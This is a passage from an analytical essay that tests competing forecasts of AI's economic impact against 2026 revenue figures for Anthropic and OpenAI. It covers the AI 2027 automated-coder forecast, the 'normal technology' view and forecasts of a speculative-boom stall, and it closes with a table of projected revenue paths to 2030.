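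Usage fees instead became Anthropic's largest source of revenue, at 79% of the total. The difference is partly a matter of labels, because customers often run agents through direct access. But much of the money comes from programmers who still supervise the AI and review at least some of its work, so the predicted revenue arrived before AI replaced the workers.

This explanation seems the most convincing, and it makes revenue a less reliable sign of capability. Even so, the AI Futures Project now uses revenue as one of three ways to forecast the "automated coder", an AI so good at programming that the leading developer would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters assume that revenue rises exponentially with scores on a general index of AI ability, then guess how much the leading developer will be earning when the automated coder arrives.

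The forecasters' median assumption is that revenue is currently growing five- to sevenfold a year. If the automated coder arrives when revenue reaches $1 trillion (a figure invented for this example), sixfold annual growth from Anthropic's $81 billion would take about 17 months to get there. But some recent growth came from higher profit margins and from using more computing power to serve customers. If better models alone would triple revenue each year, reaching $1 trillion would take 27 months. The forecasters acknowledge that their method leaves out these other causes of growth and say they tried to allow for them when choosing their growth rate. They give more weight to their estimates of uplift than to this method.

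### How much revenue does the normal technology view allow?

The normal technology view is harder to score because its guide contains no revenue forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their account of the path from capability to impact as "a very weak claim" and say that no specific impact is essential to it. They do reject a sudden takeoff and expect that limits outside the AI itself, such as how fast organizations change, will hold even if AI learns to improve itself.

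We therefore have to infer what this implies for revenue. Programmers are a useful starting point because they adopted AI early, and a profession can adopt a tool quickly without the rest of the economy changing much. The software company that He and colleagues studied was paying $856 a month per developer for Claude Code, or about $10,000 a year. If the world has 30 million programmers and all of them used AI as heavily, this one profession would generate about $300 billion a year in revenue, more than twice OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate.

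Getting from $300 billion to $1 trillion would require another 70 million people to use AI as heavily as those programmers do. At $75 a month, the current upper limit of average spending on Anthropic's enterprise plan, it would take nearly 800 million more users. These numbers are only a guide, because consumers and automated services would supply some of the money.

Narayanan and Kapoor's account is easily compatible with revenue of $300 billion in 2027, and probably with $1 trillion around 2030. A combined run rate of $1 trillion by the end of 2028 would be much harder to explain, because it would mean that many professions had changed how they work in about two years, or that a few customers were spending extraordinary sums. Several trillion dollars by 2030 would be harder still to explain.

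Falling prices complicate this test, because AI could spread to 800 million workers at $10 a month and still bring in less than $100 billion a year. Low revenue is therefore weak evidence of slow adoption unless surveys of actual use also show limited use.

Narayanan and Kapoor didn't predict the 2026 revenue figures, but the figures are consistent with their view because it fits almost any revenue through 2027. For the same reason, the figures so far can't give it much support.

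### Forecasts of a stall

People who see a speculative boom usually predict that revenue will fall short of costs, but few of them give a date. *Finance and AI Timelines*, a spring 2025 response to AI 2027, gives one. It argues that financial markets were valuing AI as a technology about as transformative as the search engine. It predicts that a recession or falling share prices would eventually make investors impatient with losses. Within 12 to 18 months, AI companies would have to shift money and staff from research to profitable products, which would slow progress.

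That period ended around October 2026, and most of the forecast was wrong. OpenAI did begin testing advertisements, and Anthropic made an operating profit in one quarter. But Anthropic still spent 60% of its revenue on research and development in the first half of the year. AI shares fell in the autumn, but investors then bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic shares.

The forecast failed partly because it assumed that building an AI researcher and earning money were competing goals. It predicted that revenue would come from office tasks such as customer service, which require different skills from AI research. Instead, developers were able to sell coding agents that also helped their own research.

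Other forecasts of a stall are still unresolved. Dubach's $150 billion test runs until the end of 2027, and Bernstein and Cummings's argument covers a decade.

The boom reading can also be stated as a ceiling on revenue. In the central case from the section on whether the spending can pay for itself, the AI industry needs $720 billion in revenue in 2028 and $1,450 billion in 2030. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate equals about 38% of the industry's revenue. If that ratio holds, the two companies need about $270 billion in 2028 and $550 billion in 2030. Someone who expects investors to lose money on the buildout as a whole would expect the two companies' revenue to be lower than that.

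### When the paths separate

The table shows OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate at the end of each year, in billions of dollars. The first row assumes that revenue triples every year, close to the growth rate in AI 2027. The second row is an inferred path for the normal technology view, in which growth starts at this autumn's pace and slows by 30% each time revenue doubles. The third row combines an assumed stall in 2027 with the ceilings above. None of the three camps has endorsed these numbers.

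| View | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early transformation | 150 | 450 | 1,350 | 12,000 | Revenue less than doubles each year through 2028, though computing is plentiful and prices are steady |
| Normal technology | 150 | 330 | 580 | 1,270 | Revenue passes $1 trillion by the end of 2028 |
| Speculative boom | 130–150 | 100–150 | under 270 | under 550 | Users' own payments exceed the ceilings in 2028 and 2030 |

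All three paths are nearly the same at the end of 2026, so we can't tell them apart from this year's revenue. A stall would become visible during 2027, when revenue would be less than half of what either other view predicts.

Early transformation and normal technology take longer to tell apart. At the end of 2027, the faster path is only 36% above the slower one. Switching between gross and net revenue can change the combined total by about a quarter, and one popular new model could account for the rest of the gap. By the end of 2028, the faster path is 2.3 times as high as the slower one, a gap too large to result from accounting differences.

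You and Bye calculate that if frontier AI revenue tripled every year, it would reach the size of today's world economy in about six years, though they don't consider this a reasonable forecast. If growth doesn't slow well before then, AI will have reshaped the whole economy, so each further year of tripling is stronger evidence of transformative impact than the last.

The record so far also doesn't test the more unusual forecast in AI 2027, that starting in 2027 AI will speed up AI research enough to bend the trends upward. Kokotajlo and colleagues based their figures for 2025 and 2026 largely on straight-line extrapolation, so someone could accept all their revenue figures for 2026 and still doubt the later acceleration.

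Newman thinks forecasts of rapid and gradual change won't differ much until AI is far more capable than it is now. Lifland replied that useful evidence will appear earlier, but people will have to look for it carefully. It might appear in revenue from uses other than programming. If Anthropic's enterprise users in many industries went from paying less than $75 a month to paying several hundred within a year, that would count against slow adoption, even if total revenue were still near the gradual forecast.

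OpenAI projects revenue of $280 billion for 2030, which is closer to the slower path than to the faster one. If Anthropic earned the same, the two together would earn $560 billion, less than half of what the slower path gives for the end of that year and slightly above the ceiling in the boom reading. OpenAI made the projection in February, before most of this year's growth, and may have wanted a target it could comfortably beat.
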